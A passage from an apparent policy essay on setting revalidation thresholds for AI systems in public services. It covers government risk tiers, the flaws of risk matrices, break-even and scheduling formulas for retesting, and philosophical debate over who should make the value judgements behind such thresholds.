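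*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from Britain's Central Digital and Data Office, sets out four tiers based mainly on what a system is for. R1 covers low-consequence tools such as internal search, and R2 covers drafting assistants and other aids to staff. R3 covers eligibility, triage and sensitive advice. R4 covers decisions with legal or safety consequences, statutory functions and systems that affect vulnerable people. The tiers leave out likelihood, which brings them closer to a grade of severity alone.

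The boundaries are still open to argument. Benefits triage is an R3 example, which fits Ruth's model. But someone who needs an advance because she can't wait for her first payment may well be vulnerable, which suggests R4. The choice has practical effects, but CDDO's document is inconsistent about them. It lists quarterly recertification as a control for R4 in one place and requires it for both R3 and R4 in another.

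New South Wales has tried to take some of the judgement out of grading. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that determines the level of oversight automatically. Two officials who give the same answers should now get the same grade, though that grade will be wrong if the scoring rule is bad.

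### Ties and reversals in risk matrices

The Australian grid gives a medium rating both to a rare but severe outcome and to an almost certain but insignificant one. A small chance of wrongly jailing people therefore gets the same rating as a near-certain but trivial glitch. Any scheme that sorts 25 combinations into three ratings must give some of them the same rating, but the problem here is that risks with the same rating can be so different.

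Schemes that multiply scores can also put risks in the wrong order. In the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A probability of 5–20% scores 2, 20–50% scores 3 and 50–80% scores 4. A financial loss of £10,000–£50,000 scores 2, £50,000–£200,000 scores 3 and £200,000–£1 million scores 4. Here are three invented faults with their expected losses (probability times amount).

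| Fault | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misprinted letters | 25% | £60,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £15,000 |
| Wrong income data | 15% | £900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | £135,000 |
| Duplicate payments | 60% | £20,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | £12,000 |

The misprinted letters outrank the wrong income data, although the expected loss from the data is nine times as large. The wrong data also tie with the duplicate payments, although the expected loss from the data is eleven times as large. This happens because each step up the impact scale multiplies the money by four or five but adds only one to the score. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, the letters would no longer outrank the data, but all three faults would tie at 6.

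The scales lose even more information at their ends. Every loss above £1 million scores 5 and every probability below 5% scores 1, so a 4% chance of losing £50 million scores 5 × 1 = 5. That ranks it below all three faults in the table, although its expected loss is £2 million.

Choosing sensible units is hard too. The toolkit rates a service delay of more than 24 hours as catastrophic and a cost to citizens of less than £1,000 as negligible. If that cost is per person (the toolkit doesn't specify), a two-day wait for a library card would rank as far more harmful than a family's loss of £900 in rent money. Teams can weight the scores and consult experts about harms that are hard to quantify, but this helps only if they notice the problem.

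Matrices are quick and make people write down their reasons, so they are reasonable for deciding which projects need a closer look. They are a poor basis for a revalidation threshold, because that threshold may itself be a probability that the model is faulty. If an official has already lowered the system's grade because faults seemed unlikely, the low likelihood counts twice, once in a laxer threshold and again in the estimate the agency compares with it. It is safer to grade severity alone and keep the five components visible. A sensible rule would let the harm to one person set the minimum grade, and let the other components raise it but never lower it. A fault that wrongly jailed forty people would then stay in the top grade despite the small number affected. Converting the grade into a numerical threshold is a separate calculation.

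### What each grade calls for

CDDO attaches numbers and duties to its tiers. Departments may make the accuracy standards stricter, but need a governance board's approval to relax them.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| After retraining | Compare with baseline | Rerun the evaluation | Repeat full evaluation, with expert review | Independent revalidation |
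| After a supplier changes the model | Notify the owner | Rerun tests, including for bias | Pause and revalidate | Halt until revalidated and signed off |

The accuracy figures suit some tasks much better than others. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, a model that clears every claim is 97% accurate and passes at R4 without catching any fraud. An arrest model about as good as the one in Chicago, with an AUC just above 0.7, would probably fail even at R2 wherever arrest is common. The duties in the lower two rows are more useful because they show how the response can grow with severity, whatever the measure.

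#### Low stakes

Netflix offers a good example of what testing is enough when an undetected fault would do little harm. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. A second AI model, called the judge, rejects bad ones. A bad explanation may annoy a viewer or make the service look foolish.

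Each week, staff sample about 300 explanations, and at least three people rate each one. The majority view counts as correct. The company measures how well the judge and each human rater agree with the majority. An alert goes off if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. If three raters score 90%, 92% and 94%, for example, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is 2 points and the threshold is 88%. The company applies the same test separately to new titles, where drift is likely to appear first.

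After an alert, another AI model uses the new ratings to rewrite the judge's instructions. A person reviews the new version before it goes live, and the old one stays available. During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the judge never fell below the threshold, so this retuning step has not been tried in live use.

The threshold depends on the raters' scores. If they had scored 88%, 92% and 96%, the standard deviation would have doubled to 4 points and the threshold would have dropped to 84%. This is sensible for film recommendations, since it avoids penalising the judge for a batch that people also find difficult. In a benefits office, it would relax the test when staff were least sure of the right answer, so a system there would also need a fixed minimum.

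A low-stakes system needs an owner, a small regular sample, a written alert rule and a way to restore the previous version, but not an outside auditor. People should also read some of the cases, because Netflix's reviewers found problems that didn't show up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that share tags but come from very different cultures.

Netflix checks the explanations for its film recommendations every week, while the law requires a test of PATTERN only once a year. A rater can judge an explanation immediately, but the outcomes PATTERN predicts take three years to observe. How often a system is tested depends on cost and outcome delay as well as severity, so the response to an alert reflects the severity grade more clearly than the test schedule does.

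#### Medium stakes and above

At R2, the system's output goes through a member of staff before it reaches the public. A drafting assistant that misstates a benefit rule does little harm if a caseworker corrects the letter. CDDO asks for drift alerts, a screen for bias and a fresh evaluation after retraining. The agency should also check that staff do correct the errors. If they have stopped reading the drafts, the assistant is in effect advising claimants directly and belongs in R3.

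At R3, the full evaluation includes a panel of subject experts and separate results for subgroups. Claimants need a defined route of appeal, and a departmental board must approve the system. R4 adds independent testing, an external fairness audit and the quarterly recertification.

A quarterly test of a tool like PATTERN could not include the three-year outcomes of people released that quarter. It could check the incoming data, the coding of each item, the share of each group in each risk category, and any older outcomes that had newly become available. An agency should write down which of these a quarterly test covers, because otherwise it can recertify a model four times a year without new evidence on whether its predictions are right.

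### Small harms to many people

A low grade based on one person's loss can be badly wrong for a system with millions of users. Suppose a benefits calculator starts underpaying 5 million households by £2 a month each. A £2 loss is negligible on the UK toolkit's scale, but together the households lose £10 million a month, and a total loss of £1 million is enough to reach the top of the financial scale. Few people will ring a helpline over £2, so the fault may last longer than a larger underpayment would. After two years, the households would have lost £240 million.

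A grader needs the spread of losses as well as the total, because an average may hide serious harm to some households. An average loss of £2 could mean that every household loses £2, or that 1% lose £200 and the rest lose nothing. In the second case, 50,000 households have a serious problem every month.

Adding up harm across people works better for lost money than for annoyance. If a recommendation service wasted one minute for each of 50 million viewers, it would waste about 95 years, but few people would consider that as bad as sending one innocent person to prison for decades. No formula settles how much weight the total deserves. A practical approach is to record both the worst plausible harm to one person and the total harm to everyone, and let either raise the grade.

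### When a tool gets a new use

Suppose a court uses a model to predict which defendants will miss their hearings, and sends text reminders to those with high scores. A false alarm results in one unnecessary text. The model would fit comfortably in R1 or R2, and it would matter little if its predictions were a few years out of date.

Then a judge asks to see the scores at bail hearings. The model, its accuracy and any drift are unchanged, but a false alarm can now put someone in jail, with the losses of work and income that Dobbie and Yang describe. The new use makes the model an R4 system, but its original validation covered only the reminders.

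The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires Australian agencies to recheck and update their impact assessment when a system's scope, usage or operation changes materially. This duty covers only the assessment document, so agencies should also retest the model. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* also calls for a review after an incident, or when the likelihood or consequence of a known risk changes. This includes cases where the use stays the same but an error would do more harm, for instance because a legislature attaches a heavier penalty to a score.

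Such rules only work if someone notices the new use. The judge in the example might get the scores from a clerk or a shared database without contacting the team that runs the model. An agency can reduce this risk by listing the permitted uses in the model's record, logging who receives its output, and requiring a new grade before anyone else gets access. If the reminder office and the bail court share one model, the retest threshold should follow the court's grade, since any drift in the scores will affect both.

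## Calculating a threshold from severity

An agency that has graded a system R4 knows that a fault would be serious, but it still has no number to compare with its monitoring results. To calculate one, it has to express the harm in the same units as the cost of a retest, usually money. The algebra is then short, but the figures that go into it are hard to estimate, especially the price of the harm.

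### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a deployed model has developed a fault, C the cost of a retest, and L the harm the fault would do if it ran until the next scheduled check. A retest takes time and may miss the fault, so let r be the share of L it would avert.

Without a retest, the expected harm is p × L. With one, the agency pays C for certain, and there is still a probability p of suffering the harm that the retest fails to avert, which is (1 − r) × L. Counting everyone's losses together, a retest is worth doing when

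C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − r) × L from both sides leaves C < p × r × L. Dividing by r × L gives the rule:

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the revalidation threshold. Because L is in the denominator, doubling the severity halves the threshold.

Weather forecasters have long used a similar rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits it to work from 1952 and 1977 and gives its simplest form, which is to act when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. If gritting a road costs $1,000 and untreated ice would cause $20,000 of damage, the road authority should grit when the chance of ice exceeds 5%. This assumes that gritting prevents all of the damage. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers actions that prevent only some of it. If M is the total loss when one acts and the event happens, including the cost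 of acting, the threshold becomes C / (L + C − M). For a retest, M is C + (1 − r) × L, so the threshold is again C / (r × L).

The simple threshold is optimal when the estimate of p is perfectly calibrated, as *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) specifies. If 10% of the models that analysts give a 2% chance of a fault turn out to be faulty, the agency will retest too late. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule to sending cases for review, where a wrong probability adds expense only if it leads to a different action than the true probability would. With a threshold of 2%, mistaking a 30% chance for a 10% chance does no damage, because the agency would retest either way.

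### Three invented systems

The figures below are invented, but the differences between them are of a realistic kind.

| System | Retest cost (C) | Harm (L) | Share averted (r) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for staff | $20,000 | $50,000 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Benefit eligibility | $150,000 | $5 million | 0.6 | 5% |
| Detention risk | $400,000 | $40 million | 0.5 | 2% |

If the search tool had a fault, a retest would avert 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 of wasted staff time. The retest costs $20,000, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a fault is above 50%. If the harm were below $25,000, the threshold would exceed 100% and a retest would never be worth its cost. For the eligibility model, a retest would avert $3 million, twenty times its cost, so a 5% chance of a fault is enough to justify it. For the detention tool, it would avert $20 million, fifty times its cost, so a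 2% chance is enough.

Suppose the agency retests the detention tool 50 times, each time with exactly a 2% chance of a fault, at a total cost of $20 million. On average, 49 tests find nothing wrong and one finds a fault, averting $20 million of harm, so the agency breaks even. A trigger for a very harmful fault ought to produce many false alarms, even though an official who judged it by how often it found a fault would probably scrap it.

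The detention fault would do eight times as much harm as the eligibility fault, but its threshold is only two and a half times lower, because the detention retest costs more and averts a smaller share of the harm. An agency can raise that share with a faster test or a more reliable repair, which would justify retesting at a lower probability of a fault. The eligibility model's share of 0.6, for example, might come from a retest that finishes when 80% of the harm is still to come, followed by a repair that prevents three-quarters of that remaining harm (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

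The threshold also rises as the next scheduled check approaches. If the $5 million of harm would build up evenly over a year, only about $417,000 of it is still to come in the last month before the check. Even if r stayed at 0.6, the threshold would then be 60%. An agency can reasonably skip an extra test when a full one is a few weeks away, but if it then postpones the full one, it has no good reason for leaving the model untested.

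If the detention harm were $4 million instead of $40 million and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. A tool with a 10% chance of a fault needs a retest at the 2% threshold but not at the 20% threshold.

People can easily disagree by that much. Dobbie and Yang estimate that pre-trial detention costs a person about $29,000 over a lifetime, counting only earnings and benefits. If a fault would wrongly detain 138 people, that comes to $4 million. Someone who thinks that lost liberty and time away from children bring the total to $290,000 a person gets $40 million. Further study of the model would not settle which figure is right, so someone with the authority to choose L needs to do so.

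### Cost rules for retraining

In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) proposes a similar rule for retraining, which is to retrain when the probability that conditions have shifted exceeds the churn cost divided by the bias cost. Churn cost covers staff time, computing and the risk that the new model is worse. Bias cost is the loss from continuing to use a stale model. This is the break-even rule with r set to 1, which is slightly high because Katz expects retraining to avoid most, but not all, of the bias cost.

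In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining saves money if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. This treats the shift as certain. If the chance of a shift were 25%, the model would have to stay stale for more than eight days for retraining to save money. In welfare or criminal justice, the cost of retraining should also include testing the new model.

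Katz contrasts this approach with control charts, which set off an alarm when results would be unusual for a stable process. The standard settings don't account for how much harm a result does, so a control chart that used them would be equally sensitive for the search tool and the detention tool.

Katz also advises doubling and halving the cost estimates to see whether the decision changes. Doubling and halving both C and L for the detention tool gives thresholds from 0.5% to 8%. If p is 10%, the agency should retest under any of these assumptions. If p is 3%, the answer depends on the estimates, so they are worth improving.

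In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) plan a series of retrainings together instead of deciding on one at a time. Their key quantity is α = c / (eN), where c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions in each period. Suppose retraining costs $90,000, an error costs $10 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a month. Then α is 0.9, so retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one month's predictions wrong.

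They also prove that the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/G) retrainings, where G is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart. If G is one percentage point in the example, the limit over ten months is 10 − √(0.9/0.01), or about 0.5, so the firm shouldn't retrain at all.

Regol and colleagues' experiments show the problem with a trigger that ignores cost. On electricity price data, one standard drift detector triggered one retraining on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The ideal schedule, worked out with hindsight, retrained 5.6 times when it was cheap and never when it was expensive. Their own method, which forecasts the accuracy of present and future models, retrained 2.5 times when it was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive. It had the lowest combined cost among the practical methods on six of seven datasets. It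 also performed well when they gave it the wrong cost ratio, which is encouraging for agencies with rough estimates. However, the experiments gave all errors the same cost, so they don't show how well the method works when one kind of error does more harm, such as putting someone in jail.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that can respond to a warning by retraining the model, alerting staff or restoring an earlier model. By default, they set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of retraining and the cost of a rollback at 20%. They had predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but the results on 13 data streams didn't support this prediction. When retraining cost little, policies that retrained frequently did best. At higher retraining costs, the three-response policy beat detector-triggered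 retraining, periodic retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of costs.

The break-even rule also applies when there is a choice of responses. Suppose the benefits office could check its incoming data for $7,500, or 5% of the cost of a full retest, and this would avert 10% of the $5 million harm. The data check is worth doing once p exceeds $7,500 / $500,000 = 1.5%. A full retest is better only when its extra benefit, p × $2.5 million, exceeds its extra cost of $142,500, so p must be above 5.7%. Adding the cheaper check raises the threshold for a full retest slightly, from 5% to 5.7%, but the office starts to act at 1.5% instead of 5%.

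### How often to schedule a check

The break-even rule covers extra tests between scheduled ones. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives a formula for the schedule itself.

In the model, a system's reliability drifts at random, and the firm can't see it between checks. The rate of drift, q, is the variance added each week. If q is 0.01 and a check gives an exact reading, the firm's estimate will typically be off by 0.1 after one week and 0.2 after four. Acting on a wrong estimate costs the firm money, for example by delaying a needed repair. This loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The weight κ (kappa) converts the squared error into a weekly loss. It is proportional to the harm from each failure and the number of cases handled, so κ is higher when failures are more severe.

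If the firm checks every h weeks at a cost of c per check, it spends c/h a week on checking. The variance starts near zero after each check and reaches qh just before the next, so it averages qh/2 and the average weekly loss is κqh/2. The total weekly cost is

c/h + κqh/2

A slightly longer interval saves money on checks at a rate of c/h² and adds losses at a rate of κq/2. The total is lowest where the two are equal. Solving c/h² = κq/2 for h gives the best interval:

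h* = √(2c / (κq))

In an invented example where c = $5,000, κ = $10,000 and q = 0.01, the best interval is √(10,000 / 100) = 10 weeks.

| Interval | Checks, per week | Losses, per week | Total, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | $1,000 | $250 | $1,250 |
| 10 weeks | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 20 weeks | $250 | $1,000 | $1,250 |

If κ rises a hundredfold, the best interval shortens only tenfold, to one week. Checking weekly costs $5,000 a week and leaves an average loss of $5,000, for a total of $10,000. Shortening the interval a hundredfold, to about 17 hours, would cut the average loss to $500 a week but raise the cost of checking to $50,000. Each time the firm halves the interval, it doubles the cost of checking and removes half of the remaining loss, which is smaller each time.

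The square root also reduces the effect of errors on the schedule. A tenfold error in κ makes the interval wrong by a factor of about 3.2 and raises the total cost by about 74%, while a tenfold error in L moves the break-even threshold by a factor of ten. An agency unsure how to price harm can therefore trust a calculated schedule more than a calculated threshold.

The formula holds only if the loss grows with the square of the error and the firm can make whatever repair a check shows is needed. Each check must also be accurate enough that its sampling noise is small compared with the drift between checks. The drift must be gradual, because a steady q poorly describes a system that works perfectly until a supplier changes a data field and then fails suddenly.

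The formula also assumes that a check shows the system's present condition, so delayed outcomes limit its use. PATTERN's outcomes take three years to observe, so comparing its predictions with those outcomes every month would only test predictions made at least three years earlier.

Zhang and Esposito applied their model to an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They scored nine areas, such as latency and conversation structure. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, so the researchers adjusted for which reviewer gave each score. Without the adjustment, the arrival of a stricter reviewer hid almost all of the agent's improvement.

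The researchers estimated that after about five weeks without a check (95% range 1 to 21 weeks), the firm's uncertainty would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. A few sudden steps account for most of the movement. When the researchers allowed for jumps at three releases and one unexplained jump in late May, the remaining scores on the main index were consistent with no drift, so the system didn't fit the formula's assumption of gradual drift very well.

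Five weeks is also an estimate of how long a reading stays informative, not of the best interval between checks. Zhang and Esposito did not calculate that interval because they observed neither the cost of a batch nor the loss weight. The estimate comes from one interviewing system over five months, so it is no reason for a benefits office to check every five weeks.

### Letting evidence expire

An agency could also give its evidence an expiry date. Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that confidence in a decision to run a system falls over time unless someone renews the evidence, even if the system stays the same. They propose recertifying the system when confidence falls below a threshold, τ (tau), which is set in advance and is higher where human safety is at stake.

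As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah suggest that confidence might fall exponentially at a rate λ (lambda). If it starts at Conf₀, it reaches the threshold τ after a time of ln(Conf₀/τ) / λ. If an agency starts at 95% confidence and λ is 0.02 a month, it has to recertify after 2.7 months with τ at 90%, or after about 15 months with τ at 70%. Srivastava and Sah stress that real decay often comes in jumps. Nobody has tested their framework against the results of actual decisions.

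They don't derive τ from costs, but an agency can do so with the break-even rule. If the agency treats its confidence as the probability that the model has no fault, τ is 1 minus the revalidation threshold. That makes τ 98% for the invented detention tool, 95% for eligibility and 50% for search. This use of "confidence" is looser than theirs. They define it as how well the evidence supports a decision and say explicitly that it is not a probability about the world.

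The same idea improves the break-even rule. An agency shouldn't leave p at zero just because no alarm has gone off. Suppose each model has a 0.5% chance of developing a hidden fault in any month. With no other evidence, p would pass the detention tool's 2% threshold just after the fourth month and the eligibility model's 5% threshold in the eleventh, and each would then be due for a test. The search tool wouldn't reach its 50% threshold for eleven and a half years. A known change, such as a new benefit rule, would justify raising p immediately.

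### Checks that cannot change anything

If a department has no power to alter or suspend its model, r is zero. The threshold C / (r × L) then has no finite value, and no probability of a fault is high enough to justify the test. Zhang and Esposito prove this more generally: if a firm can't base its repairs on the results of an evaluation, the evaluation has no value to the firm, however large or frequent it is.

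Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove a related result about human review of AI decisions. Information that can't change the chosen action has no decision value, even if it greatly improves the prediction. In one of their simulations, a human signal improved predictions substantially but had no decision value, because one safe action remained best whatever the signal was. They also compared radiologists with a model that reads chest X-rays. When they set the threshold for a positive decision at a probability of five-sixths, an average of 97.4% of the strongest disagreements would have left the decision unchanged.

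For a deployed system, this means planning possible responses before commissioning a test. A contract that lets a department suspend a supplier's model, or a manual process that can take over, raises r. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the threshold, just as halving the cost of the test would. In the interviewing study, findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed its production system only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the firm may have been limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, though it may have been saving up changes for each release.

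Someone other than the operator may act on a test's results. A prison service might be unable to change a tool whose design is fixed by law, but published test results could lead a court to give the tool's scores less weight or a legislature to change the law. An agency should count these effects in r, or it will conclude that it never needs to test the tools it has the least power to change.

A test can also be pointless because the answer is already clear. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test only in between. Similarly, an agency that is nearly sure its detention tool is faulty is above the upper threshold, and should stop relying on the scores immediately instead of waiting for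 a full test to confirm the fault.

The value of a test also depends on how much data it uses. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) measures what doctors lose by not knowing whether using a model is the best choice. In a case study on deaths after heart attacks, the loss from that uncertainty, scaled up to the United States, was equivalent to 400 missed cases or 19,600 extra false alarms a year. At the study's 2% decision cut-off, one missed case counts as much as 49 false alarms. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to estimate the value of a validation study of a given size. An agency could use this to choose the size of a retest, whereas the break-even rule takes the test and its cost as given.

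### Where the calculation fails

For rare catastrophic faults, the threshold becomes too small to use. Suppose a fault in a national detention system would do $2 billion of harm, and a retest still costs $400,000 and averts half of that harm. The threshold is 0.04%, or one chance in 2,500. No monitoring data could reliably distinguish a probability just above that from one just below it. Even thirty years without a fault would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of nearly 10% a year. The calculation also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2 million, and many people would reasonably pay more to avoid the chance of the larger loss.

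Some harms are also hard to price. An agency can record lost wages, but two months in prison or a family's eviction has no market price. Leaving such harms out of L values them at zero, and including them requires someone to make up a number. Katz acknowledges that some organisations can't estimate the cost of a stale model because its effects are diffuse or contested. In that case the calculation shows what people would have to believe for a given threshold to be right, but it can't resolve their disagreement.

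A third problem is that the agency pays for the retest while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose $4.5 million of the eligibility model's $5 million harm falls on claimants and only $500,000 on the department. If the department counts only its own losses, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%, the same as for the search tool. If the model underpays people, the department may save money by not fixing it.

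Counting everyone's losses fixes part of this, but the total still doesn't show who bears them. If a fault moved wrongful detentions from one group to another without changing their number, the total harm would be unchanged, so L would be zero and the rule would never require a test.

### Limits that no saving can relax

A sensible response to all three problems is to back up the calculation with fixed limits. One is a maximum interval between full tests, such as a year for the detention tool, however low p seems. Another is a maximum error rate, so that, for example, the agency must retest the eligibility model if an audit finds that it has wrongly stopped payments to more than 1% of eligible claimants. The agency retests as soon as the system crosses the calculated threshold or reaches either limit, so cost estimates can lead it to test earlier but cannot delay a test beyond the fixed limits.

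The maximum interval doesn't depend on p, so it still works when nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Neither limit depends on L, so the agency doesn't have to put a price on liberty, and a department can't count its own savings as offsetting claimants' losses. If the agency applies the error limit to each group separately, it can also catch faults that move harm from one group to another.

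Some experimental evidence supports a fixed interval. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations of retraining policies. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat triggers based on the error rate or a statistical drift detector after sudden or gradual drift, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. The error-rate triggers used most of their retraining budget on noise before the drift began, and the drift detector missed gradual change. Triggers did better only when old patterns kept returning. The study concerned retraining rather than retesting, none of its triggers weighed costs against harm, and outcomes were available immediately. It therefore supports having a schedule as a backup to a trigger, but can't show how long the interval should be.

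Other results are more favorable to triggers. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), retraining every year for nine years cost 45 units and gave an average AUC of 0.661. Updating only after signs of drift gave 0.641 at a reported cost of 12 units. The updates the paper lists add up to only 7 units, but either figure is far below 45. Whether that saving justifies losing 0.020 of AUC depends on what the model is used to decide.

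A fixed limit can make an agency spend more on testing than the value of the harm it averts. Suppose each yearly test of the detention tool has only a 0.5% chance of finding a fault. The agency will spend an average of $80 million for every fault it finds, and each will avert $20 million of harm by its own estimate. The same money might protect more people elsewhere. This is a strong objection if the estimates of p and L are good, but the limit exists because they may not be. The limit also makes the agency defend one public number, instead of quietly revising L whenever its budget is tight. A department short of money could drop the extra tests of its search tool, but would still have to retest the detention tool within the year.

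## Who should decide the threshold

In the invented detention example, pricing the harm at $4 million instead of $40 million raised the threshold from 2% to 20%. The two prices reflect different views of what people lose when they go to jail. More research on the model would not show which view is right, so someone has to choose. If no one assigns that choice, it falls to whoever configures the monitoring software, who may not realise they are making it.

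### Why the choice is a matter of governance

Lowering a retesting threshold means fewer missed faults but more false alarms. Suppose an agency compares predicted with actual fraud every quarter. On average, a healthy model's predictions match actual fraud, while a faulty model overpredicts it by 15%. Chance makes the quarterly figures vary around these averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Here is roughly what would happen in 100 checks of each model.

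| Retest if overprediction exceeds | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 2 |
| 7.5% | 7 | 7 |
| 10% | 2 | 16 |

More data would reduce both kinds of error. With the data it has, the agency can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

The right balance depends on how bad each error is. If a missed fault is as bad as a needless retest, 7.5% is the best of the three thresholds, with 14 errors instead of 18. If a missed fault is ten times as bad, the errors at the three thresholds are equivalent to 36, 77 and 162 needless retests, so 5% is best by a wide margin.

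Data on the model can't supply that ratio. Monitoring records contain predictions, outcomes and dates, but not the value of two months of Daniel's liberty. Outside research can help by measuring the income people lose after detention, but no study can establish how much that loss matters compared with a crime that detention prevented.

Someone therefore has to make a value judgement. The argument that this person should have to answer for it depends on a further premise, that officials who impose risks on people owe them reasons and a way to object. Most people accept this for sentencing laws, and a threshold that affects how long a faulty detention score stays in use is a similar kind of decision. The premise is about government, so a music service could leave its threshold to an engineer even though setting it also takes a value judgement.

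### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers of science were debating a more general version of this problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that value judgements are part of scientific work itself, not just of choosing what to study. He reasoned that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

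A technical team that reports "no retest needed" has accepted the hypothesis that the deployed model is still fit for its use. It has therefore judged, perhaps without noticing, how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner thought that ignoring such judgements doesn't make scientists more objective, because they still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". On his account, the team should tell the official how serious it assumed a mistake would be.

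Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, then accepting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey face the same probability with very different stakes, so no single verdict can suit both. Always applying the strictest standard would give the wrong answer for every less demanding use. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the doctor and the vet the probability and let each decide.

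Jeffrey's division of labour suits a monitoring team. Suppose the team finds a 4% chance of a fault in a data feed shared by the three invented systems in the threshold calculation. The detention tool needs a retest because its threshold is 2%, but the eligibility model (5%) and the search tool (50%) do not. If the team declared the feed sound or faulty, it would mislead the officials responsible for at least one of the systems. Under Jeffrey's division, the team would report the 4%, and officials would compare that with thresholds they had already set.

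Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 4% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he ranked this among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that they might be fatal. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise policymakers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. An adviser has to put some figure in the report, and so has to decide when an estimate is good enough to send.

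A more practical answer to Jeffrey came from the regulation of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Heather Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes the traditional picture, in which experts measure a risk and other people then negotiate what to do about it. Her *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that value judgements have already shaped the measurement before those people receive it.

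Her main example is a 1978 study of rats by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts. In 1990, the seven pathologists couldn't readily agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. Treating every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while treating them all as malignant risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because liver damage was visible in the rats on the two higher doses, and those rats had most of the borderline growths.

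Assumptions about how dioxin works mattered even more. Countries that assumed it was harmless below a certain dose permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which assumed that any dose carried some risk. Douglas argues that when scientists have to choose under real uncertainty, and can foresee who will suffer if they are wrong, they should take that harm into account. She doesn't think values can settle which assumption is true, since wanting a chemical to be safe is no evidence that it is.

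A fraud team makes choices like these too. Suppose its model predicted 300 frauds in a sample, and reviewers find 240 clear frauds and 40 cases that might be honest mistakes. If the team counts the 40 as honest, the model has overpredicted by 25%. If it counts them as fraud, the figure is 7%. With a retest threshold of 20%, the way the team counts borderline cases determines whether the model is retested, and an official who sees only the final percentage won't know that the team had to choose how to count them.

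Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore a good starting point, but the official needs more than a probability. The team should also report any choice it made that, made differently, would have put the result on the other side of the threshold. This list will usually be short enough for an official to read, unlike a list of every decision in the analysis. The official should settle recurring choices, such as how to treat borderline cases, before the results come in.

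### The case for leaving it to technical staff

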